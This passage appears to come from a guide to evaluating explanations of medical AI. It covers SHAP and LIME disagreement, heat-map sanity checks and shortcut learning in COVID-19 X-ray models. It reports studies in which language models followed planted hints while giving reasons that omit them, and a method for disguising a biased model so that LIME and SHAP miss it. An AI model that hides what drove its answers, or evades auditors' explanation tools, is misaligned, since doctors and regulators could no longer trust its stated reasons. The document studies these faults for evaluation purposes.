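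Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to models trained on criminal records, loans, news articles and photographs. One was a neural network with seven inputs, trained on the records of defendants scored by COMPAS. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings of these inputs were negatively correlated for several defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Agreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position.

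LIME and SHAP agreed well on photographs when both ranked large patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between two other methods, which ranked single pixels, was 0.001. Disagreement depends heavily on the data, the method and the size of the parts being ranked. It was generally at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, which is worrying because people most need post-hoc explanations for neural networks.

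Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

The methods measure different things, so some disagreement between them is expected. In the sepsis example, 20 points from SHAP and 26 from LIME both follow from their definitions. But this justifies the difference only if the person reading the number knows which definition produced it, and a doctor who sees a bar labelled "lactate" usually doesn't. Accepting the disagreement also leaves a lender free to run several methods and report whichever reasons look best.

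*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defends explanations more modestly, as signals to use alongside other checks on a model. It also proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with the developer controlling how much they agree. Agreement would make the explanations less confusing, but it wouldn't prove them faithful, since two methods can make the same mistake.

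### Models built to hide a bias

A developer can also deliberately make these methods give misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a model can appear unbiased on those cases while discriminating against real people. They began with a model that classified defendants purely by race. After they disguised it, LIME ranked an irrelevant input as the most important for every defendant in the test. The disguise worked less well against SHAP, but SHAP still failed to rank race first for 84% of defendants when the disguise used one irrelevant input, and for 67% when it used two.

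Disguising a model in this way takes deliberate effort, so the possibility gives little reason to doubt an honest hospital's explanations. It matters to regulators who must judge a lender by the explanations it supplies. They would do better to compare the model's decisions on real applicants from different groups, because a disguised model must still discriminate against real applicants to serve its purpose. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such manipulation, but regulators with access to the real decisions need not rely on one.

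### What an attribution cannot predict

An attribution of "lactate: +20" does not guarantee that a lower lactate would have lowered the score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this inference can fail completely for any attribution method with two properties. The first is that the numbers add up to the difference between the patient's output and the reference output. The second is that, if the model is simply a sum of separate curves, one for each input, each input's number depends only on its own curve. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the reference case to the patient.

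The problem arises even with a single input. Two models both predict a 5% risk for a reference patient with a lactate of 1 and a 25% risk for a real patient with a lactate of 4, so both attribute +20 percentage points to lactate. In the first model, risk rises steadily with lactate, so a slightly lower lactate would reduce the patient's predicted risk. In the second, risk climbs to 35% at a lactate of 3 and then falls to 25% at 4, so a slightly lower lactate would raise it.

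Bilodeau and colleagues showed that if the possible models are flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, one can always construct such a pair. They treat the reader of an attribution as someone running a test, for example of whether the score falls as an input rises. The test's sensitivity is its chance of detecting a falling score, and its specificity is its chance of correctly clearing a rising one, both taken for the worst-case model. For any test based only on the attribution,

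$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A rule that always has at least an 80% chance of detecting a falling score therefore also has at least an 80% chance of a false alarm for some model whose score is rising, which is no better than guessing without the attribution.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so they also tested neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and tried to predict from the attributions whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and other methods that use only inputs near the case being explained did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images. The tabular networks were small and the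 experiments did not include boosted trees, so the results don't show how often SHAP would mislead about a hospital's tree model.

Researchers made this kind of inference in a study of cancer trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues. They took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. This inference is unsafe. When the sepsis patient was compared with the reference patient who had low blood pressure, her own blood pressure got a Shapley value of exactly 0, yet changing it would have cut her risk by 30 points.

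SHAP correctly divides up the difference from the reference case, and all the methods correctly describe a linear model. But the theorem shows that SHAP's division can't be relied on to predict what changing an input would do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then rerunning the model to find out. They calculate that a user needs about 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether small changes in 10 inputs affect a fairly smooth model. But a doctor who only wants to know whether the alert would have gone off with a normal lactate needs only one run.

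### SHAP in a heart-failure study

*Artificial intelligence for detecting acute heart failure on chest CT* (Miger, Ørting and colleagues, 2026) describes a boosted-tree model tested on 234 patients who came to a Copenhagen emergency department short of breath. A separate program first measures the organs on the scan. The model then uses 12 inputs, including age, the volume of the left atrium of the heart, the density of the lungs and the amount of fluid around them. Its AUROC was 0.95 against the radiologists' reports. It is a research model that would need European certification before wider use.

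The published example shows one patient's SHAP values as a row of arrows. Red arrows pointing right mark inputs that raised the score, blue arrows pointing left mark inputs that lowered it, and longer arrows mean larger contributions. A doctor could compare the arrows with the scan, and if one showed that a large volume of fluid had raised the score but she could not see that fluid, she would have good reason to doubt the output.

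The arrows' lengths are harder to interpret because they are in log-odds, the quantity $z$ that the logistic formula turns into a probability. An arrow of length 1 would raise a 5% risk to 12.5%, but a 50% risk to 73%. The model's probabilities also matched the observed rates imperfectly, so converting the total into a percentage would not reliably give the patient's chance of having heart failure.

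Two of the 12 inputs are the volume of fluid around the lungs and the ratio of that volume to the volume of the lungs. They will usually rise together, so SHAP may divide the credit for the fluid between two arrows. A doctor who looked at only one would then underestimate the fluid's effect. Miger and colleagues suggest that SHAP could help doctors verify individual cases, but their study tested the model's diagnoses and did not measure whether the arrows were faithful or helped anyone.

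### What to state beside an attribution

Twelve of the 15 clinicians whom Haas and colleagues interviewed ranked SHAP first among three kinds of explanation, although seven of them found something about it unclear, such as what a SHAP value was. A SHAP display can therefore need a caption even when people like it.

The caption should name the reference case and give its output, because the numbers have no meaning without them. It should also give the unit, the method and how the method fills in missing inputs. If some inputs usually move together or have a joint effect, the display should group them or include a note that the split between them is partly a convention. A LIME explanation should include a figure for how closely the small model matched the large one. A counterfactual should include a note that other changes would also have altered the output, and should list the most important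 ones.

The caption should also report at least one direct rerun for any input that the doctor might want to check, and make clear that the numbers describe the score and not the disease. For the invented sepsis patient, it could read:

The model gives this patient a risk score of 50%, compared with 5% for a patient without fever, low blood pressure or high lactate. SHAP divides the difference of 45 percentage points into 5 for fever, 20 for low blood pressure and 20 for high lactate. Low blood pressure and high lactate together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits the extra equally between them. If lactate had been normal and the other two findings unchanged, the score would have been 20%. These figures show how the model calculated the score, but not what is causing the illness or what treatment would do.

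## Checking heat maps on medical images

A heat map is a feature attribution drawn over a picture. The program colours each pixel or region of an X-ray according to its attribution score, often using red for the parts that mattered most. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. Attribution methods appeared in 37 of them, and Grad-CAM, one method of making heat maps, appeared in 20.

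A radiologist can see at a glance whether a heat map marks the place on the X-ray where she would have looked. A match shows that the map is plausible, but not that it is faithful, meaning that it marks what the model relied on. Testing faithfulness requires changing the model or the image.

### How a program calculates the map

The simplest kind of heat map, the gradient map, shows for each pixel how much the score for a diagnosis would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The value for pixel $i$ is $\partial y/\partial x_i$, where $y$ is the score and $x_i$ is the pixel's brightness. One backward pass through the network computes the values for all the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradient maps on networks that classify photographs.

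The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each input, not how much each input contributed to it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that only adds two weighted inputs, $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Its gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$ for every input, so a healthy patient and a sick one would get the same map. A neural network's gradient does vary between images, but it can still mislead. If a large tumour has already pushed the score close to its maximum, small changes to the tumour's pixels barely affect the score, and the tumour may look unimportant. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem because it also counts the sensitivity at points between the reference image and the patient's image.

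Grad-CAM works with larger units than pixels. Networks for images usually search for patterns in several layers, and the last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each feature map records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, calculate the heat map from these grids in four steps:

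1. Find how sensitive the score $y$ is to each cell of each feature map $A^k$.
2. Average the sensitivities over the $Z$ cells of each feature map to get its weight, $\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results.
4. Replace negative totals with zero and stretch the grid over the image.

Here is an invented network with two feature maps and four cells, applied to a chest X-ray to get a score for pneumonia.

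| Part of the X-ray | First map (weight 0.5) | Second map (weight −0.2) | Total | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Upper right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Lower left | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lower right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The upper right counted against pneumonia and the lower right played no part, but both are blank on the heat map. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative totals to show only the regions that support the diagnosis, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. A doctor therefore can't use an ordinary Grad-CAM map to find evidence against the diagnosis. The map is also blurred. In two of the networks the researchers used, the grid had only 14 by 14 cells, so a small lump in the lung might fill less than one cell.

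### What a bright region means

Suppose the heat map for a pneumonia score is bright over the lower left lung. The network's score was sensitive to something there, which might have been the cloudiness of an infection, an old scar, a chest tube or the graininess of the image. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, point out that pneumonia appears on X-rays mainly as cloudiness, which is a texture, so marking an area leaves out the most relevant fact. The doctor will probably supply a medical reason of her own, and she can't tell from the map whether the network used the same one.

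Doctors may also overestimate how well they understand such displays. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 eye doctors saw six kinds of explanation, and their actual comprehension often differed from their own assessment of it. In another study, radiologists found attribution maps of prostate scans hard to interpret.

### Randomising the model's weights

A heat map that describes a model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the image. They recalculated the maps at each stage and measured how similar they were to the originals.

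Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, so they passed. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM to get a sharper picture, hardly changed either. Both methods still outlined the object when the network could no longer recognise it. The researchers found that these maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training.

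Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. On a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the map still showed the bird after the researchers had randomised several layers. But the ranking of the pixels from most negative to most positive lost all correlation with the original ranking almost immediately. Someone who only looked at the maps would have missed this, so the test needs a numerical comparison that distinguishes positive from negative values.

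The failure of Guided Grad-CAM is awkward because Selvaraju and colleagues had reported that it helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both made the same predictions. Perhaps those people noticed small differences that the similarity measures did not capture. An explanation may also do well with users while depending very little on the model.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. If a heat map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on random diagnoses instead of the real ones, it can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. Guided Backpropagation still marked plausible parts of the image after the labels were shuffled.

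These results may not carry over to another kind of image. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on specially made images that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Both the ordinary gradient map and Guided Backpropagation passed. The paper concludes that the result depends on the task and the data, and that the test gives no reason to prefer either method. A hospital should therefore want to see the test done on its own model and kind of scan. It will usually have to ask the maker for this, since a buyer can rarely change the weights. A map that passes depends on the model but may still describe it badly.

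### Comparing the map with radiologists' marks

Developers often check heat maps against the regions that experts mark. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 study of seven heat-map methods led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, including fluid, enlarged hearts and medical devices. Three other radiologists then marked the same X-rays, which showed how closely the two groups agreed.

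The team used two measures. The first was overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. A map that covers a whole tumour and twice that area of healthy lung has an overlap of one third. The second was the hit rate, how often the brightest point of the map falls inside the experts' outline.

Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap was on average 24% worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and 76.2% worse for lung lesions. Its hit rate was on average 29.4% worse. It did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes, as expected with such a coarse grid. It overlapped better than the radiologists on two findings, and its maps tended to be more accurate when the model was more confident.

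The result for devices such as pacemakers and tubes is the hardest to explain. The model detected them very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the heat map fell on the device in only about 36% of cases. Grad-CAM may have marked the wrong place, or the model may have recognised these patients by something other than the device. The team acknowledged that it is difficult to know which explanation is correct.

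The comparison therefore can't measure faithfulness. A program that coloured the lungs on every X-ray would do fairly well on large lung findings without using the model, while a perfectly faithful map would do badly if the model relied on a letter in the corner. Poor agreement is still a good reason to investigate. A map that agrees well can help a doctor find the abnormality, but she would need other evidence that the model used it.

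### Repeating the map on retrained models

Training is partly random, so the same instructions and the same X-rays can produce different networks. A developer can train the network several times and draw a map for the same patient each time. If the networks are equally accurate but their maps mark different regions, a doctor should not treat any one of those regions as the place where the disease shows. Each map could still accurately show what its own network relied on, so the test is more useful for judging how far to generalise from a map than for judging whether the map is correct.

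The main results of the 2022 comparison with radiologists came from 30 networks combined. When the team instead used the best single network for each finding, the heat maps overlapped less with the radiologists' outlines for all ten findings. This evidence is indirect, but a hospital that runs a single network should not assume that the published figures apply to its maps. It should also repeat the checks whenever the maker retrains the model.

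### The COVID-19 X-ray study

Early in the pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of versions, because following published instructions can produce "a whole range of models".

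The training data had an obvious weakness because the X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from different sources. The 408 with it came from a collection of figures in scientific papers and images from websites, and the 112,120 without it came from a single American hospital. A network could get nearly every answer right by using any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, to recognise where an image came from.

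DeGrave and colleagues first tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere. Using a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, they trained models on each dataset and tested them on both. The AUROC was about 0.99 on new images from the same sources as the training data, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset. Random guessing gives 0.5, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The researchers had expected fewer problems with the Spanish data, because the images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region, but models trained on it failed in the same way.

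They also considered innocent explanations for the gap. Simpler models were no better at handling images from elsewhere. The Spanish patients might have had infections that didn't show on an X-ray, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only those in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

Heat maps then suggested what the models were using. Some were bright over the lungs, where one would look for the disease. Others were bright over the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, or over arrows that someone had added to a published figure. On one X-ray of a patient with COVID-19, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and on another, only the diaphragm was bright.

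As well as examining the maps, the researchers swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. Converted from log-odds, the model's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50% for the negative X-ray. For the positive X-ray it fell from almost 100% to 98.8%, which is a large change in the odds but would not have altered the diagnosis. They repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray also raised its score, because patients in the two sources tended to be positioned differently.

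The maps alone would have left much more uncertainty. In a University of Washington Allen School account (2021), Janizek warns that the system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems became clear only over many images. A hospital that checked three maps and saw the lungs highlighted in each could easily have approved the model. Even when a map marked a letter, it was only by swapping the letter that someone could see how much it mattered.

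Some shortcuts have no location for a heat map to mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested COVID-19 datasets with programs that each detected one specific shortcut. In COVIDx, an early public dataset, image sharpness and contrast differed between patients with and without the disease. The heat map for a network that used sharpness might highlight the lungs and look medically sensible. Three datasets assembled by medical professionals did not have these two shortcuts.

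Testing at another hospital can miss shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, just as well on images from elsewhere. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model that relied partly on recognising men would keep some of its accuracy at the second. They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of the disease. They inferred this share rather than measuring it directly, but the swapped markers and the fall in accuracy support it well.

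DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. But the problem extends beyond COVID-19, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding more data doesn't necessarily fix it. It is better for each hospital to contribute X-rays both with and without the disease, so that the source of an image no longer indicates whether the disease is present.

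### Altering the image until the diagnosis flips

A counterfactual explanation of an image is a second image that the model classifies differently, though it is as similar as possible to the first. It can show what kind of change affects the classification, as well as where. If the altered X-ray has cloudier lungs and the score rises, the model probably responds to cloudiness. If the only visible change is a different letter in the corner, the model has learned a shortcut.

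Changing pixels at random would rarely produce a believable X-ray, so researchers train networks to alter the images. One network, $G$, turns X-rays without the disease into X-rays with it, and another, $F$, does the reverse. Two more networks are trained to distinguish the results from real X-rays, which pushes $G$ and $F$ to produce realistic images. The training also penalises the difference $\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1$ between an original image $x$ and the result of applying $G$ and then $F$ to it, which discourages the networks from producing an X-ray that looks like a different patient's.

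DeGrave and colleagues used this method on their COVID-19 data. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, so the data contained real signs of disease that a model could learn. But the networks also frequently added or removed side markers and changed the edges of the image. The altered images reliably fooled the original models, which suggests that the changes included most of the features those models were using. Training each network took about a week on one graphics card, much longer than drawing a heat map.

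These networks learned how the two groups of images differ, without any information about the model they were meant to explain. Even if that model had ignored the side markers, the networks would still have changed them. Mertes and colleagues address this by adding the model's decision to the training, so that the altered image has to change that model's output. Even then, one altered image may contain several changes, some of which had no effect. A developer can find out which changes affected the output by undoing them one at a time and running the model after each step, for example after restoring the original letter while leaving the lungs cloudy.

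Mertes and colleagues also compared altered images with two kinds of heat map, using a model that detects pneumonia. The 118 participants, who had no medical training, understood the model better with the altered images and were more satisfied and more trusting. Ud Din and colleagues call this the most rigorous evaluation in their review, but radiologists may react differently. The reviewers rated about three in five of their studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. They found that heat maps were linked more often to better impressions among clinicians than to better decisions.

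## Checking whether a language model's stated reasons drove its answer

A language model explains its answer in sentences, which can name the exact finding or guideline behind a diagnosis, while a heat map can only mark a place. Many models also write a chain of thought, step-by-step text that comes before the answer or with it. Developers often treat this text as a record of how the model works. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought and estimated that 22% built a method or a safety argument on that assumption. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did.

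Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's language model about a stable patient with tiredness, low iron and loose stools, and adds that she wonders about coeliac disease, a reaction to gluten that damages the gut. The model ranks coeliac disease first and cites the three findings. Those are good medical reasons, but the model might have ranked something else first if the doctor hadn't mentioned coeliac disease. The hospital can check by removing that mention and running the model again.

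### Three tests from outside the model

In a hint test, the tester adds a cue that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the tester checks whether its stated reasons mention the cue. In an ablation test, the tester removes a finding that the model cited and checks whether the answer changes. In a rewording test, the tester changes the phrasing but keeps all the facts, so if the answer changes, it must have depended on something other than the facts.

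The tests began outside medicine. Turpin and colleagues (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023) gave models example questions whose right answer was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on new questions too, which cut their accuracy by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Lanham and colleagues (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023) edited the chain of thought by cutting it short, adding mistakes or paraphrasing it. These edits changed the answers much more on some tasks than on others. In 2025 Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions for two newer models that write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

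### Planting a hint in a medical question

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the tests used the same 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. For the hint test, they added a line stating that a particular option was correct and asked for an answer with two to four sentences of reasoning.

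| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a correct hint | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Gave the wrong answer that the hint named | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

A line that names the correct answer resembles an instruction, so the models unsurprisingly followed it. The problem is that two of them gave medical reasons for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Claude mentioned the wrong hint in about half of its explanations, but it followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it. A doctor who saw the hint mentioned would at least know to discount the answer.

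None of the models mentioned a correct hint, although correct hints changed about one answer in ten. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar asymmetry on logic puzzles, acknowledging 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same holds for the hospital's adviser, a doctor whose suspicion is right will rarely learn that it influenced the answer. She may then mistake the answer for independent support for her opinion, as with the sepsis alert that followed her antibiotic order.

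Afolabi and colleagues detected mentions of the hint by searching for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtle ones. The search matched human judgement in every explanation they checked by hand.

They also repeated the test of answer positions. They gave each model three examples with the right answer at B, then a question whose right answer was elsewhere. The models wrongly chose B in only 1 or 2 cases out of 100. This did not reproduce Turpin's result, perhaps because newer models are more robust or because these exam questions were easier. The explanations never mentioned the positions, but this was not a failing, since the positions had almost no effect on the answers.

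### Hints in newer models, and where the mention appears

The general hint result has held up across many models. Young planted Chen's six kinds of hint in 498 questions for 12 open-weight models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. When a hint changed the answer, the share of chains that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that expressed a user's opinion, the kind closest to a doctor's suspicion, in 53.9% of cases.

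These models write a long "thinking" text, which many products hide or shorten, and then the answer that the user reads. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. A hospital buying an AI adviser should therefore ask which text the maker tested, because good results for the thinking text are weak evidence about the explanation the doctor sees.

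Even counting mentions is difficult. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that expressed an opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Classifiers can disagree about whether a chain's passing reference to the user's opinion counts as acknowledging its influence. The ranking of models may also depend on the classifier, so a difference of a few points between two products means little.

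### Removing the findings that a model cites

For their ablation test, Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quotation at a time in the question with a marker for missing text and asked it again. This test removes evidence from the case, whereas Lanham's tests edited the reasoning.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
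|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any removal | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Average accuracy after a removal | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Removals that spoiled a correct answer | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Removals that corrected a wrong answer | 31% | 14% | 22% |

About nine in ten of the cited findings could disappear without changing the answer. Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that removals helped more often than they harmed, and they take this as likely evidence that the reasons were unfaithful. But the last two rows of the table are percentages of very different numbers of questions. ChatGPT-5 got 92 questions right and 8 wrong, so spoiling 5% of the first group costs 4.6 correct answers on average, and correcting 31% of the second gains only 2.5. On balance the removals did harm, which is why accuracy fell for all three models. (The text of the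 paper puts Claude's fall at one percentage point, but its tables give eight, which also fits the last two rows.)

The paper includes a small survey in which five doctors and ten laypeople rated the models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The doctors rated ChatGPT-5 clearly higher than the other two for accuracy and completeness, but the laypeople saw little difference overall. The doctors' ratings covered logical consistency, accuracy and possible harm, none of which measures faithfulness.

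*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a larger ablation test of six models on 150 questions of the same kind. The models were smaller or cheaper than the leading commercial ones, and two of them, MedGemma and OpenBioLLM, were built for medicine. Each model cited five clinical concepts per question. The researchers removed explicit mentions of one concept from the question, asked the model again, and counted the concept as necessary if the answer changed.

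Only 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary by this measure, or fewer than 1.2 out of five. (The paper's figures for the individual models average about 25%.) MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest share, 13%, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, 33%. Across the models, 19.2% of symptoms were necessary, compared with 31.8% of anatomical findings.

The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). All six models showed this pattern, although for OpenBioLLM the difference could be due to chance. Bolla and colleagues suggest that the models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible clinical language.

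They also found that two models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts (the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number of distinct concepts across the two lists). They sensibly warn against treating agreement between models as corroboration, but the 8.8% is weak evidence for that warning. When the same model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists overlapped by only 3% to 13%. Much of the difference between models may therefore arise because a model chooses or words concepts differently each time.

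One of the paper's worked examples is also hard to interpret. The question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and an abnormal blood vessel at the heart, and GPT-4o-mini's answer includes five concepts as reasons. Two of the three that count as necessary are DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder) and underactive parathyroid glands. Both are conclusions that don't appear among the baby's findings printed in the paper, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

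### Rewording the case

Bolla and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to reword each question in three ways while keeping every clinical detail. MedGemma's answer stayed the same 90% of the time, but OpenBioLLM's did only 49% of the time. A doctor could hardly rely on OpenBioLLM's reasons when another doctor's phrasing of the same case would so often change its diagnosis.

Some of these changes may have come from facts lost in the rewriting. In the newborn's case, one version replaced the small jaw and cleft palate with "distinct facial features", at least in the shortened form that the paper prints, and GPT-4o-mini changed its diagnosis. Because that version left out two clinical details, the new diagnosis may not be due to phrasing alone. A hospital that runs this test should have a clinician confirm that each new version contains the same facts.

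A stable answer doesn't prove that the stated reasons are faithful either. A model that recognised a published exam question would give the same answer to every version of it, whatever reasons it wrote.

### When a finding counts but removing it changes nothing

If either of two findings is enough for a diagnosis, removing one leaves the answer the same, even if the model used both. Afolabi and colleagues therefore call their figure a lower bound on how much the cited findings matter. Jiang and colleagues likewise note that removing one step doesn't show whether the step was unnecessary or repeated information still in the question.

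A question can repeat the removed information almost word for word. One of Afolabi's sample questions describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair, and white blood cells containing large bubbles full of microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. The test removes the words "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says that the boy has been in hospital several times for bacterial infections.

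A hypothetical program shows how much the test can miss. It gives 3 points for silver hair, 3 for the abnormal cells and 1 for infections, and diagnoses the syndrome if the total is at least 4. By design, it uses every finding it cites. An easy case has all three findings, and a harder case has all but the silver hair.

| What the tester removes | Easy case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 points, names the syndrome | 4 points, names the syndrome |
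| Infections | 6 points, same answer | 3 points, answer changes |
| Abnormal cells | 4 points, same answer | 1 point, answer changes |
| Silver hair | 4 points, same answer | Not present |
| Any two findings | 1 or 3 points, answer changes | 0 points, answer changes |

The score for necessary findings is 0 out of 3 in the easy case and 2 out of 2 in the harder one, even though the program applies the same rule to both and a list of its findings would be equally faithful in each. Easy cases tend to contain more evidence than the diagnosis needs, and models usually get them right. Redundant evidence could therefore lower the scores for correct answers even when the model takes no shortcuts.

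Bolla's results fit this explanation. Easy questions, which most of the models answered correctly, had lower scores than hard ones. For MiniMax, the share of necessary concepts was 3.5% on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones, although there were only 23 hard questions. Shortcuts would produce the same pattern. Models would also produce it if they depended on their written steps only for hard problems, a third explanation that Barez and colleagues discuss. Removing one finding at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

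Redundant routes inside the model can also hide a finding's effect. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that when experimenters block one route, another can take over. A model may have reached its answer through both the silver hair and a memorised exam question, in which case deleting the hair would leave the answer unchanged.

Unstable answers cause the opposite error, making irrelevant findings look necessary. Suppose a model randomly gives one answer to a question 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. Two runs of the unchanged question will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so an ablation test would count about a third of all findings as necessary even if none of them mattered. Models are usually less consistent on questions they get wrong, which would raise the scores for wrong answers. Among the questions on which MedGemma's answers varied most between identical runs,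 90% of the removals changed the answer, which looks more like instability than unusually faithful reasoning. Bolla and colleagues report no comparison with rerunning the unchanged question, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 21.2% and 39.8% comes from instability.

The two medical studies therefore show only that a doctor can't assume each cited finding was needed for the answer, not that 77% or 90% of the stated reasons were false. That is still useful to know when she suspects that a cited finding is an error in the record.

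### Whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make a different objection to hint tests. They argue that any short account of a huge parallel computation must leave things out, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They tested three small models and repeated part of the work on two larger ones, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B.

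At least 80% of the small models' chains were unfaithful by the hint test. Zaman and Srivastava then replaced these chains with three dots. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so those chains had affected the answer even though they never mentioned the hint.

They also ran each question 128 times to see whether the model would eventually mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Google's small Gemma model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other small models stayed below 50%. The small models rarely mentioned hints hidden in formatting or data tags, however many times they were run.

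The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its runs has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 runs ($1-0.87^{16}$). The result suggests that the model can report the hint, but a doctor normally reads only one answer, which in this example would omit the hint 87% of the time.

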